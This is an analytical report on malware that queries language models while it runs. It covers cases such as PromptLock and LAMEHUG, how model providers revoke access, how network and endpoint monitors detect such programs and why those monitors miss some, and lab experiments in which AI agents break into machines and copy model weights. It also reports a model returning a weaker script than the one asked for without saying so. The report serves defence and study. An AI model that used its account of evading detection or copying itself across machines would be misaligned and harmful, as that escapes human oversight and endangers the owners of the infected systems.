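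PromptLock was a university research project, as ESET learned two days after announcing the program, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Researchers at the engineering school had built it to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from beginning to end, and had just published a paper about it. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype whose program file needs to contain only instructions in ordinary language, and a model writes the malicious code during the attack.

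ESET's researchers said from the start that they had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). Their technical description also proved accurate, but they could not tell from the file who had written it or why. An upload to VirusTotal proves only that somebody had a copy of a program, and that person may be a victim, a criminal testing a new version or a doctoral student.

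Some samples show signs of coming from researchers rather than criminals. Unit 42 found AI ransomware samples that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody, including the attacker, could recover the money. It also found programs set up to attack only the computer they were running on, and samples that had been uploaded only once, from a university or security company. None of these signs is conclusive, but together they make a research origin much more likely.

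Some later reports do not fully reflect the correction. In November 2025, Google included PromptLock in a table of malware it had detected that year, marking it as experimental and a proof of concept. ESET's announcement of PromptSpy, five months after NYU came forward, still called PromptLock the first known case of AI-driven ransomware and counted it among ESET's malware discoveries. A reader who relied on either could easily mistake a university prototype for evidence that criminals had adopted the technique.

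PromptLock is still good evidence that ransomware can use a model to write its code. A 20-billion-parameter open-weight model was enough for the prototype. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size take about 10 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

### Whether any of them carried a model or spread by itself

None of these programs carried its own weights. CLOSEDQUORUM's file was too small to contain a model like Gemma 4. At 16.4 MB, it could hold at most 33 million parameters at 4 bits each, and the smallest Gemma 4 model is about sixty times as large. PromptLock used an open-weight model that had to be already running on a computer the program could reach.

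PROMPTFLUX tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and to network folders that the infected computer could open. A copy left on a drive usually does nothing until someone opens it, so this does not make PROMPTFLUX a worm. The copying did not involve the model, and each copy would have depended on the same Gemini key.

SANDWORM_MODE comes closer, but its AI component was fully disabled in the samples that researchers have seen. The security company Socket reported in early 2026 on this worm, which spreads through the software packages developers share. SC Media says the component was meant to rewrite the worm's code using Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Socket thought the worm's creators were probably still testing it.

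If that component had been switched on, SANDWORM_MODE would have used a local model that the victim had already installed. On machines without Ollama, the worm could presumably have kept spreading unchanged. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* calls the feature clear evidence of experimentation with AI-assisted mutation. That is fair, but the feature concerns how the worm disguises itself. Ordinary code spread the worm, and no model weights would have moved between machines.

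The known cases do not test the central step of autonomous replication. No one has reported malware installing a working model on a new machine outside a laboratory, and none of these programs used a model to spread from one computer to another.

### How far the case reports go

A single sample is enough to prove that a design exists. Analysts can be most confident about a program's dependencies. A program that calls a hosted model must contain or fetch a key and an address, which researchers can find by taking the program apart. This usually also shows which model the program uses and whether it can recover from a bad answer.

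Measuring how often the design works requires a count of attempts as well as successes, and none of these reports has one. The attackers know how LAMEHUG performed, and Hugging Face may have records of the requests, but collecting more copies of the program would not reveal either. Google's label "observed in operations" means that someone used a program against real targets, whether or not the AI feature helped.

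Security companies' broader assessments are cautious but changing. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no experimental AI technique in malware that fundamentally changed the threat. Later that year, in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, its director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, still described such campaigns as nascent and without major impact. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks. The two views are compatible because attackers can run an autonomous agent from their own computers without using runtime-LLM malware.

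The table covers the programs that researchers had documented by September 2026.

| Program | How it reaches a model | What the AI feature cannot do without | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | Open-weight Qwen model, hosted by Hugging Face | A valid key, a connection to Hugging Face, commands that work first time | Used against Ukrainian government bodies; success rate unknown |
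| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | An installed tool with a working login or local model, and enough permission | Observed in operations |
| MalTerminal | Hosted GPT-4 | A valid OpenAI key and continued service of the model | No reported attack |
| PROMPTFLUX | Hosted Gemini | A valid key, and rewrites that leave the program working | Experimental; accounts disabled |
| HONESTCUE | Hosted Gemini | Access to Gemini and code that runs | Probably a proof of concept |
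| PromptSpy | Hosted Gemini | A valid key, which the operators can replace from their server | Possibly a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four hosted models | At least one provider that accepts its key and answers | No confirmed deployment; no complete run observed |
| PromptLock | Open-weight gpt-oss:20b, running outside the program | A reachable computer already running the model | New York University research prototype |
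| SANDWORM_MODE | Local model through the victim's copy of Ollama | Ollama and a suitable model on the infected machine | Working worm, but AI feature disabled in the samples seen |

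## How far model providers can cut off access

Six of the nine programs in the table depend on a company's servers for every model response. QUIETVAULT may too, if the AI tool it finds uses a hosted model. A provider that discovers the misuse can therefore disrupt the program without touching the victim's computer. How much this achieves depends on which measure the provider takes and whether anyone is still operating the malware.

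### What each measure does to installed software

| Measure | Effect on copies already on victims' machines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The copy gets no usable answer to that request | The request has to look harmful |
| Limit the rate | Copies that share a key get fewer answers | Little effect on a program that asks only once or twice |
| Cancel a key | Every copy using that key loses the model | Some operators can send a new key |
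| Close an account | All of the account's keys stop working | The attacker may have other accounts |
| Retire a model | Copies that name the model get no answers, whatever key they use | Legitimate customers lose the model too |
| Pass evidence to others | None directly | Someone else has to act on it |

Cancelling a key, closing an account or retiring a model can stop the AI feature on every machine at once, but the malware stays installed and the rest of the program keeps running. LAMEHUG would then collect nothing, but PromptSpy's operators could still control the phone. Unlike a company that only sells access to a model, Google could also act against PromptSpy on the phone itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Play Protect, the security software built into most Android phones, blocks known versions of the program.

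Refusals work better against installed software than against a person typing requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and was refused. When the attacker claimed an innocent purpose, Gemini helped. A program with fixed instructions cannot try a different explanation. Its developer can test the wording before release, but that helps only until the provider changes the model or its filters. Google changed both after finding PROMPTFLUX and says Gemini can now refuse to help with attacks of that type, though it gives no figures. A request like HONESTCUE's, which looks harmless out of context, would be much harder to catch.

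A rate limit's effect depends on how often a program sends requests and how many copies share its key. Google published two of LAMEHUG's requests, one for system information and one for documents. If those are the only two, a thousand infected machines would send 2,000 requests in total. A thousand copies of the PROMPTFLUX version designed to rewrite itself every hour would send 24,000 a day, which would be easier to notice and limit.

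Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 900 per account. The campaign did not involve malware, but a per-account limit would do little against anyone with thousands of accounts.

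Retiring a model affects everyone who uses it, but it can stop programs even when their operators can replace a revoked API key. PromptSpy's code specifies one Gemini model. Its operators can send it a new key, but if Google withdrew that model, they would probably have to release a new version of the program. PROMPTFLUX could keep working after a routine model update, but probably not if Google withdrew every release of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model it used.

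Evidence from a provider can help others act outside its own service. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's command-and-control server. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this information helped it disrupt the wider campaign. Anthropic says it shares findings with authorities and other AI companies. After investigating a network of fake dating apps, it also gave Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers.

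### PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG compared

PROMPTFLUX was about as easy for a provider to cut off as such a program could be. Google ran the model, controlled the key and could close the accounts, and Google reported that the program was still being tested and was not in use against victims. Each rewritten version had to contain the original key, so cancelling that key would cut off every version, however different its code looked.

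Without access to the model, existing copies of PROMPTFLUX would have remained but could no longer have rewritten themselves. They would have lost their main advantage over conventional malware, because ordinary antivirus software is good at recognising files that don't change. Google does not say when it disabled the access. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider can cut a program off, but weak evidence about how quickly it would do so once the program was spreading.

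Google could not do any of this to LAMEHUG, because Alibaba made the model and Hugging Face hosted it. Hugging Face could block the requests or cancel the API key, which the attackers had probably stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't mention any cut-off in its account of LAMEHUG, but Hugging Face may have acted without Google reporting it.

Cancelling the key would disable the AI feature in copies of PROMPTFLUX already on victims' machines, and would do the same to LAMEHUG if it had no way to receive a new key. Losing access would affect the attackers' next version differently in the two cases. Google controls access to Gemini, so people it has banned must either get back in under another identity or switch to a different model, which may respond differently to their instructions. The weights of LAMEHUG's model are public, so if Hugging Face shut the attackers out, they could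 use the same model somewhere else, with instructions they had already tested.

Billy Leonard, tech lead at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* that Google can add safety features to Gemini in response to misuse, but he asked whether hackers who download open models are "able to turn down the guardrails." He was talking about refusals by models that attackers run themselves, rather than about revoking access keys. LAMEHUG did not yet pose that problem, because its model ran on Hugging Face's servers, where Hugging Face could still screen requests.

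There is some evidence that people who misuse models choose them partly for their weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

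### Spare keys and several providers

SentinelOne's researchers are right that an embedded key is a basic weakness in a program that has only one and cannot replace it. But PromptSpy's key can be replaced and CLOSEDQUORUM uses four providers, so neither program depends on a single key.

Using several providers also makes discovery more likely. Suppose that each of four providers has a 30% chance of finding and cancelling its key within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all four cancel their keys is less than 1%, so the program would almost certainly still have a model. But the chance that at least one provider finds its key is 76%, compared with 30% for a program that uses a single provider. If one provider traces the requests to a copy of the malware and shares it, the other three can look for their own keys. Extra providers therefore protect the malware well only if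 the providers don't warn one another.

CLOSEDQUORUM's choice of providers may make such warnings less likely. Two of its four models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google. American and Chinese providers may not trust each other enough to exchange evidence quickly. Anthropic, for example, accuses DeepSeek and Alibaba of taking Claude's outputs through fraudulent accounts.

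### Stolen and resold access

A stolen key is harder for a provider to deal with than one the attacker registered, because the misuse is mixed in with a real customer's requests and cancelling the key interrupts that customer's work. Anthropic notes that thieves can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that their activity appears to come from the owner.

Stolen keys can keep working for weeks. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In spring 2026, a lone activist hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A person was directing AI agents in both cases, so neither involved runtime-LLM malware. A key inside malware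 might not last as long, because analysts who obtain the program can often extract the key from its file.

Even a few days of access would be enough for many attacks. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. LAMEHUG may have needed its key for only minutes on each machine. But software meant to survive and multiply indefinitely would need new keys for as long as it ran. An agent that can break into companies might be able to steal them. Anthropic describes a group that broke into an AI company's testing system, took the company's keys and switched to using them for its own attacks. People were running that operation, but it suggests that a capable agent could keep its access for longer than any one key lasts.

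Cancelling a stolen key also fails if the thief can steal its replacement. In one scheme that Anthropic investigated, malware on customers' computers kept collecting new logins after the old ones were reset. In that case, cancelling stolen credentials works only if the customer also removes the malware.

Attackers can also buy access from illegal resellers. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC was describing AI-assisted attacks in general, and the quotation does not indicate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models.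 The split matters because a provider can end a reseller's access by closing the accounts behind it, but no provider can cut off an attacker who runs an open model.

Prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises a Google report from September. The increase could mean that more criminals want access, providers are closing accounts faster, or both. It suggests that working access to good models is scarce enough to be worth paying for.

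Buyers of model access do not always get the model they were promised. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that an underground service advertised as an independent model relied on commercial ones, so their providers could still cut it off. One reseller in Anthropic's report sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Malware written for one model could easily fail if its requests went to another.

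Closing a reseller's accounts can cut off all its customers at once, but only until the reseller replaces the accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. Alibaba had people to redirect its traffic, but malware that nobody is operating could recover from a ban only if its author had built in a way to get new access.

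### What the providers' reports leave out

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. The report covers only operations that Anthropic had found and disrupted, so it provides little evidence about the company's success rate. Anthropic also warns that these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. The three weeks and the month are how long attackers used stolen keys, not how long Anthropic took to act once it noticed.

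Each provider also sees only the requests that reach its own models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had probably used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It did not believe they had used Gemini, so it had to infer AI's role from the code, which included an invented severity score and unusually thorough explanatory notes. The company whose model they used may have had a full record of the exchange, but it may never have noticed it.

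Companies also choose what to publish and have reputations to protect. Anthropic reports that only one of the misuse cases it describes, which involved copying a model's abilities, used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It points to the safeguards on those models, which may well be the reason, and Zhipu's retreat from Fable supports that explanation. But attackers might also have preferred cheaper models or used the strongest ones without Anthropic noticing.

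Google repeatedly states in its reports that it disabled the "assets" associated with an attacker. For the malware cases, it does not say how long after the first malicious request it cut off access, how soon the same people returned, or how many infected machines lost access when a program had reached victims. Those figures would be the best measure of how much providers constrain runtime-LLM malware, and providers could collect at least some of them. They could not collect them for malware that uses a local model, because its requests would never reach them.

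## How many such programs have been found, and how they are detected

Model providers could count the malicious programs that call their models, but they publish few figures. Outside researchers mostly search large collections of suspicious files, where they have found a few dozen programs at most. A company defending its own network instead has to notice one such program among thousands of computers whose users call AI models every day.

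### Searching files for keys and instructions

Malware that calls a hosted model often contains an API key and instructions in plain language, which other malware does not. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro looked for both in a year of uploads to VirusTotal. Providers issue keys in recognisable formats, so a rule can flag any file that contains one. Their rule flagged more than 7,000 samples, with over 6,000 different keys.

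Most of these files were not malware. Security Affairs describes them as mainly harmless leaks, which can happen when a developer leaves a key inside a legitimate program. There were about 1.2 samples per key, which fits that explanation because copies of one malicious program would tend to share a key.

The search for instructions was more selective. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro looked for text structured like a request to a model, then used small language models to judge whether its purpose was malicious. They found MalTerminal and many other offensive tools, including assistants for security testers and programs that look for software flaws. Their research group, SentinelLABS, concluded that the use of such malware was "still limited and largely experimental".

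Cisco Talos released CAIRN, a search project, in September 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 search filters. Some match the internet addresses of model providers, and others match the names of software that runs local models. CAIRN works from existing records about a suspicious file, such as the text it contains, what it did in a test environment and how antivirus products labelled it, and never opens or runs the file itself.

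Before building CAIRN, Fetterman reviewed the publicly reported cases. About a year after LAMEHUG, he counted roughly nine named families, some of them research prototypes, according to TechSpot. He found about 20 more samples while developing CAIRN. His nine cannot be exactly the nine programs described earlier, because those include CLOSEDQUORUM, which CAIRN uncovered. In late October 2026, Cisco Talos reported NIK C2, another AI-enabled system for controlling infected computers, which it had observed in the wild.

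### What the searches miss

Each search can find only programs that contain the traces it looks for. Delamotte says in *LLM Malware In the Wild* that the rule for detecting API keys covered OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the nine programs described earlier, only MalTerminal needs a key from either company, so a search for those keys alone would have missed LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT, the two seen in real operations. The search for instructions could have caught more of the nine because it does not depend on the provider.

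CAIRN looks for more kinds of trace, but it also counts more kinds of program. Fetterman's definition includes malware that attacks AI systems or steals logins for them, and one of the filters looks for text meant to mislead the AI tools that analysts use. Such programs may never call a model. For example, Recorded Future's *AI Malware* lists FRUITSHELL in the same timeline as LAMEHUG, but describes FRUITSHELL's embedded instructions as an attempt to get past AI-based analysis. Some of the 20 further samples may be similar.

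Searches of VirusTotal are also limited to files that people have uploaded. The public learned of LAMEHUG because CERT-UA investigated an attack. Such searches are therefore best at finding relatives of programs that researchers already know.

CAIRN sorts its results into three tiers, as Markovic (2026) explains in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. The lowest tier means only that a file contains AI-related text. The middle tier means that a combination of traces suggests the program uses AI, and the top tier is for confirmed members of named families. None of the tiers measures success rates.

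In November 2025, Google knew of at least five malware families that used AI (Geller, 2025, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*). In August 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis of 405 samples with any link to AI.

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, 2025 | VirusTotal samples containing a model provider's key | More than 7,000, most of them harmless |
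| Google, November 2025 | Malware families that use AI | At least five |
| Unit 42, August 2026 | Samples with any link to AI, including the name | 405, of which 12 had appeared on customers' computers |
| Talos, September 2026 | Named families of AI-integrated malware, then further samples | Roughly nine, then about 20 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because the surveys counted different things. None of the surveys estimates the number of infected computers.

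### Why the count is low

Fetterman told Wired that when LAMEHUG appeared, he expected a "big boom of AI-enabled malware". The low count could mean that few attackers use the technique, that it offers them little, or that researchers cannot see most of this malware.

Unit 42's figures seem to support the first explanation. Only 12 of its 405 samples (3%) had appeared on customers' computers, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, which its makers probably wrote with a model's help. The other 393 samples were mainly research code, files that companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

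However, Unit 42's records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, and CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG that July. A program written after June 2025 could not have appeared in those records, even if it later spread widely. A dataset published in August 2026 probably includes such programs, and Unit 42 would have counted them among the 97% with no sign of reaching a customer. Its analysis is good evidence that this malware was rare before LAMEHUG, but much weaker evidence about the following year.

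If few attackers use the technique, the most likely reason is that they gain little from it. An attacker can get the necessary commands from a model in advance and release a program that needs no model provider, or run an agent on a separate computer that the victim can't reach. In August 2026, Cisco Talos described attackers as "heavily leveraging AI capabilities in their pipelines", meaning the tools and processes they use to prepare and run attacks. The UK's NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise sharply that autumn. If a model is more useful to attackers outside malware than inside it, we would expect them to use AI heavily but seldom within the malware itself.

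This explanation fits simple document stealers better than programs that have to adapt, such as PromptSpy or a worm that must find its own way into each machine. The number of programs found could therefore rise quickly if models became good enough to run such a worm, even though few attackers have used the technique so far.

Researchers may also be missing many of these programs. Check Point Research (2026) notes that most of the visible evidence of criminals' AI use comes from forums, where the less sophisticated ones post, and that more capable developers leave far fewer traces there. Such developers are probably underrepresented on VirusTotal too, since a careful group attacking a handful of targets gives people few chances to upload its program. CAIRN's results are direct evidence of an undercount, because one researcher's systematic search raised the total from about nine to nearly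 30, at least by his broad definition.

Large-scale use would probably be noticed despite poor visibility, though. If a program were on many thousands of machines, someone would probably upload it for analysis, and if it called a hosted model, the provider would receive many similar requests. The low count is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread criminal use, but a small number of targeted operations could have gone undetected.

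### What a defender can see on the network

A program that calls a hosted model first looks up the provider's address through the domain name system (DNS). It then opens a connection and agrees with the provider's server on a secret for encrypting everything they exchange. The program sends its API key and instructions only after that, so anyone watching the connection from outside sees scrambled data, just as they would if an employee were using a chatbot in a browser.

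*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) lists what encryption leaves exposed: the sizes, direction, timing and bursts of data packets. An observer can also see the destination. Network traffic does not show which program on the computer made the call, but software on the computer can record that. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about employees' unapproved use of AI agents, gives the example of Sysmon, a Windows tool that logs each new process (a running program) and its connections, and can also log which process made each DNS lookup.

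| Where a defender looks | What is visible | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company's network | Destination, time, amount of data | Content, and which program made the call |
| The computer itself | Which program made the call, what started it, which files and commands it used | Usually the content of the encrypted exchange |
| The model provider | The full request and reply, the key and the account | What the computer did with the reply |

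Packet sizes and timing can reveal more than one might expect. Many chatbots send their answers piece by piece, so the size of each encrypted packet gives away roughly how long each piece is. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used this to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and to infer the topic of 53%. In another study it cites, researchers could tell which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. (An F1 score combines how many identifications are right with how many cases the method finds, and 1 is perfect.)

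This method has serious drawbacks for catching malware. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that the defender needs equipment on the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets only a probability as a result. The method cannot identify the program or user responsible. It also infers what employees are discussing with their AI tools, which many companies would not want to know. For a program like LAMEHUG, which may have made only two requests, there would be very little traffic to classify.

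A simpler method checks both the destination of a call and the program that made it. *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic, raises an alert when a scripting tool or a program without a trusted digital signature makes a DNS lookup for any of more than a hundred AI addresses. Elastic rates the alert as medium severity and warns that trusted applications can set it off. It advises investigators to check what started the program, whether it is set to run again after a restart, and what else it did.

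AI services are now common enough that malicious traffic can blend in with that of ordinary users. Microsoft (2025) found SesameOp, a program that used an OpenAI service to relay messages between intruders and a network they had been in for several months. It did not run a model. Akamai found malware that sent traffic to an address imitating that of a chat model, with no sign that a model was answering. Neither program runs an agent, so neither counts as runtime-LLM malware.

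### Why flagging every call does not work

Suppose a company has 10,000 office computers, one of which is infected with a program that calls a hosted model. On a typical day, people use AI services for work on 1,600 of the others. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a common problem in security.

A rule that flags every computer contacting an AI service catches the infected one. It also flags the 1,600 legitimate users, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

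**true alarms ÷ all alarms = 1 ÷ 1,601 ≈ 0.06%**

If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, checking one day's alarms takes 400 hours. The company would have to switch the rule off or ignore its alarms.

Knowing which program made the call helps a great deal. Suppose this information clears 99% of the legitimate computers while the infected one is still flagged. The company then gets 16 false alarms a day along with the true one, and an analyst could check all 17 in just over four hours. A detector that reads packet sizes would have to be extremely accurate to do as well. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a benchmark in which a classifier identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy, averaged across the models. Telling malicious use from legitimate use is a different and probably harder task, but even a detector that wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the legitimate computers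 would produce about 37 false alarms a day.

The result is very different for a server with no reason to call a model, such as one that stores payroll records. If the company has 500 such servers and none of them legitimately contacts an AI service, the crude rule produces no false alarms, so even a single call from one of them deserves immediate investigation.

How easy the traffic is to spot also depends on the program. CLOSEDQUORUM queries as many as four model companies in turn, which few office programs are likely to do. But when QUIETVAULT uses an AI tool that the victim has installed, the company expects to see both the destination and the program making the call. A defender would have to notice what started the tool or which files it was reading.

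### Signs of a local model

Software that runs its own model sends nothing to a provider, so none of the rules above would catch it. Running a model does leave other signs. Air and colleagues list four from their replication experiments:

- very large file transfers
- unusual use of the GPU
- a new inference service, the program that loads a model and answers requests
- scanning of the network for other machines

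The transfer is the most distinctive of these because of its size. A request to a hosted model and its reply may total a few kilobytes, while the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model are over a million times as large, even at 4 bits per parameter. The weights in Air and colleagues' largest experiment totaled about 119 GB. The processor load can last much longer than the transfer, because the machine does the inference that a provider's computers would otherwise do.

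Security companies already sell tools that look for some of these signs, mainly to find employees who run models without permission. Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* describes detections for new files in model-weight formats, lookups of the websites that distribute models, and the programs that run them. Ordinary AI work can produce some of the same signs. Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* lists software developers, data scientists, hobbyists and applications with a built-in model as known sources of false positives. Splunk supplies that detection switched off and recommends that companies first record who has permission to run models.

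As with calls to a hosted model, the value of an alarm depends on what is normal for the machine. A new inference service on a receptionist's computer is much stronger evidence of a problem than one on a machine learning engineer's.

### Restricting connections

The most direct defence against malware that calls a hosted model is to stop it reaching the provider. Microsoft recommends that companies use firewall and proxy settings to limit unauthorised access to outside services. Akamai advises them to work out which AI services they need and restrict connections to the rest. Blocking every AI service would not disrupt the work of servers like the one in the payroll example.

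Detection is harder on office computers because their users need some AI services. A company can route all approved use through a gateway, its own server that passes requests on to the provider. Any direct contact with a provider then breaks the company's rules. In the example above, the previously useless rule would produce no false alarms if all 1,600 users went through the gateway. In practice, some employees would still try unapproved tools, but far fewer than 1,600 a day.

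A gateway can also read the requests, which an observer on the network cannot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tests a gateway that looks for hidden marks placed in a company's documents. If a program sends a marked document to a model, the gateway recognises the mark and blocks all further requests. In one run against test ransomware that used a model at several stages of an attack, the gateway detected a mark after 63 seconds and blocked the next two requests. The ransomware therefore couldn't use the model to decide what to do or to write a ransom note, and it stopped without encrypting anything.

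That test included only two defended runs, and the ransomware made 6 model calls in one and 16 in the other before the gateway detected it. The marks can help only when a program sends documents to its model, which LAMEHUG did not do. Reading every request also means reading what employees write to their AI tools, which *Detecting Shadow AI* argues a monitoring tool should avoid.

Blocking providers has no effect on a program with a local model. To contain such a program, a company can divide its network into segments so that an infected machine can reach only a few others. Akamai recommends this to limit how far any intruder can move. Segments also restrict where the program can send a copy of its weights, and the company can monitor the boundaries between them for transfers of many gigabytes.

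### Protecting keys and watching behaviour

Companies can make stolen access scarcer by protecting their own keys. The thousands of harmless files that SentinelLABS found are a problem because anyone who finds a key in a public file may be able to use it. Developers can set spending limits on keys, keep them out of the programs they distribute, and cancel any that become public. Elastic advises replacing every login that an attacker might have seen during an intrusion.

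A company that runs its own model may have no key to protect, but it still has to control who can reach the model. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* describes a rule that raises an alert when Ollama accepts a connection from outside the network. Ollama has no built-in way to check who is connecting, so an attacker could use an exposed copy.

Behavioural monitoring detects a program by what its commands do, regardless of how it got them. A document stealer has to open many files and send them somewhere, and ransomware has to encrypt many files, whether a programmer or a model wrote the code. Unit 42 reports that none of its samples needed a new method of detection. However, the samples it saw on customers' computers did not get their commands from a model, so this does not directly test whether monitoring catches programs that do. Monitoring should still catch LAMEHUG,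 whose model returned routine commands. It is less certain to catch an agent that tries a different approach on each machine, although that agent would still have to scan the network and break in.

Detection also has to be fast. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their experiments took an hour or less. Microsoft recommends letting security software block threats and investigate alerts automatically, but each false alarm may then interrupt somebody's work. Automatic blocking is therefore easiest to justify on servers that never call or run a model, and hardest on the computers of people who do both every day.

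## Experiments in copying a model from machine to machine

No one has found malware that installs a working model on a new machine, so the evidence about how reliably software can do this comes from laboratory experiments. Experiments up to 2025 either tested the steps separately or gave the model access to the second machine. In 2026, two groups built systems that also had to break into each new machine. Both systems spread, but most attempts failed, and the researchers had given every target a flaw to exploit.

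### Copying without breaking in

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, installing them on new computers, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. These scores overstate the model's reliability because it passes a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt is enough for a 50% score. RepliBench also scores each task separately, whereas in a real attempt the steps follow one another and a failure at any of them can end the run.

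In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They had each of 32 models control an agent, and told the agent to copy itself to a second container (a lightweight simulated computer) on the same server. They gave the agent the login details it needed to obtain that container. The agent had to transfer its weights and harness, identify and install the missing software, and start the model and harness. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests.

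Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, one of them a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, each succeeded seven times, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded three times. With so few trials, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to copy themselves more often (a correlation of 0.69), so copying may improve as models become more capable, even if no one trains them for it.

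The Fudan researchers point out that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer, but their second container had a datacentre GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the trials did not test copying to an ordinary PC. They also did not test whether an agent could get into a machine whose owner wanted to keep it out.

### Code written at run time

An agent that breaks into machines has to write code that works on computers its author has never seen. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (November 2025) reported a small test of this. The security company had two older OpenAI models write scripts to detect whether a computer was real or virtual, a check some malware makes to avoid running on analysts' test machines. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

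| Where the script ran | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The results on the physical computer mean little, because a script that always returned "physical" would have passed all 20 times. On the cloud desktop, the scripts almost always failed. Netskope concluded that unreliable code was limiting this kind of malware.

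That conclusion was already out of date for newer models. In an early test, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 times on the cloud desktop. But GPT-5 was also less compliant. When Netskope asked it for a different, more harmful script, it returned a safer one that did not do what Netskope had requested. Malware running unattended can't use harmless code any more than broken code, so a model that programs better does not automatically make malware more reliable.

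### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a machine before copying a model to it. In most of the runs, the agent worked in one container and attacked a web application in another. Each application held login details for the machine it ran on and had a single planted weakness that was easy to exploit. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely expose such login details. The targets had no web firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection software.

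The researchers scored each run against eight milestones. Four covered breaking in: finding the application, obtaining the login details, logging in and gaining administrator access. The other four covered copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting an inference service and getting an answer from the new copy. A run counted as successful only if the new copy answered.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the first target.

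| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
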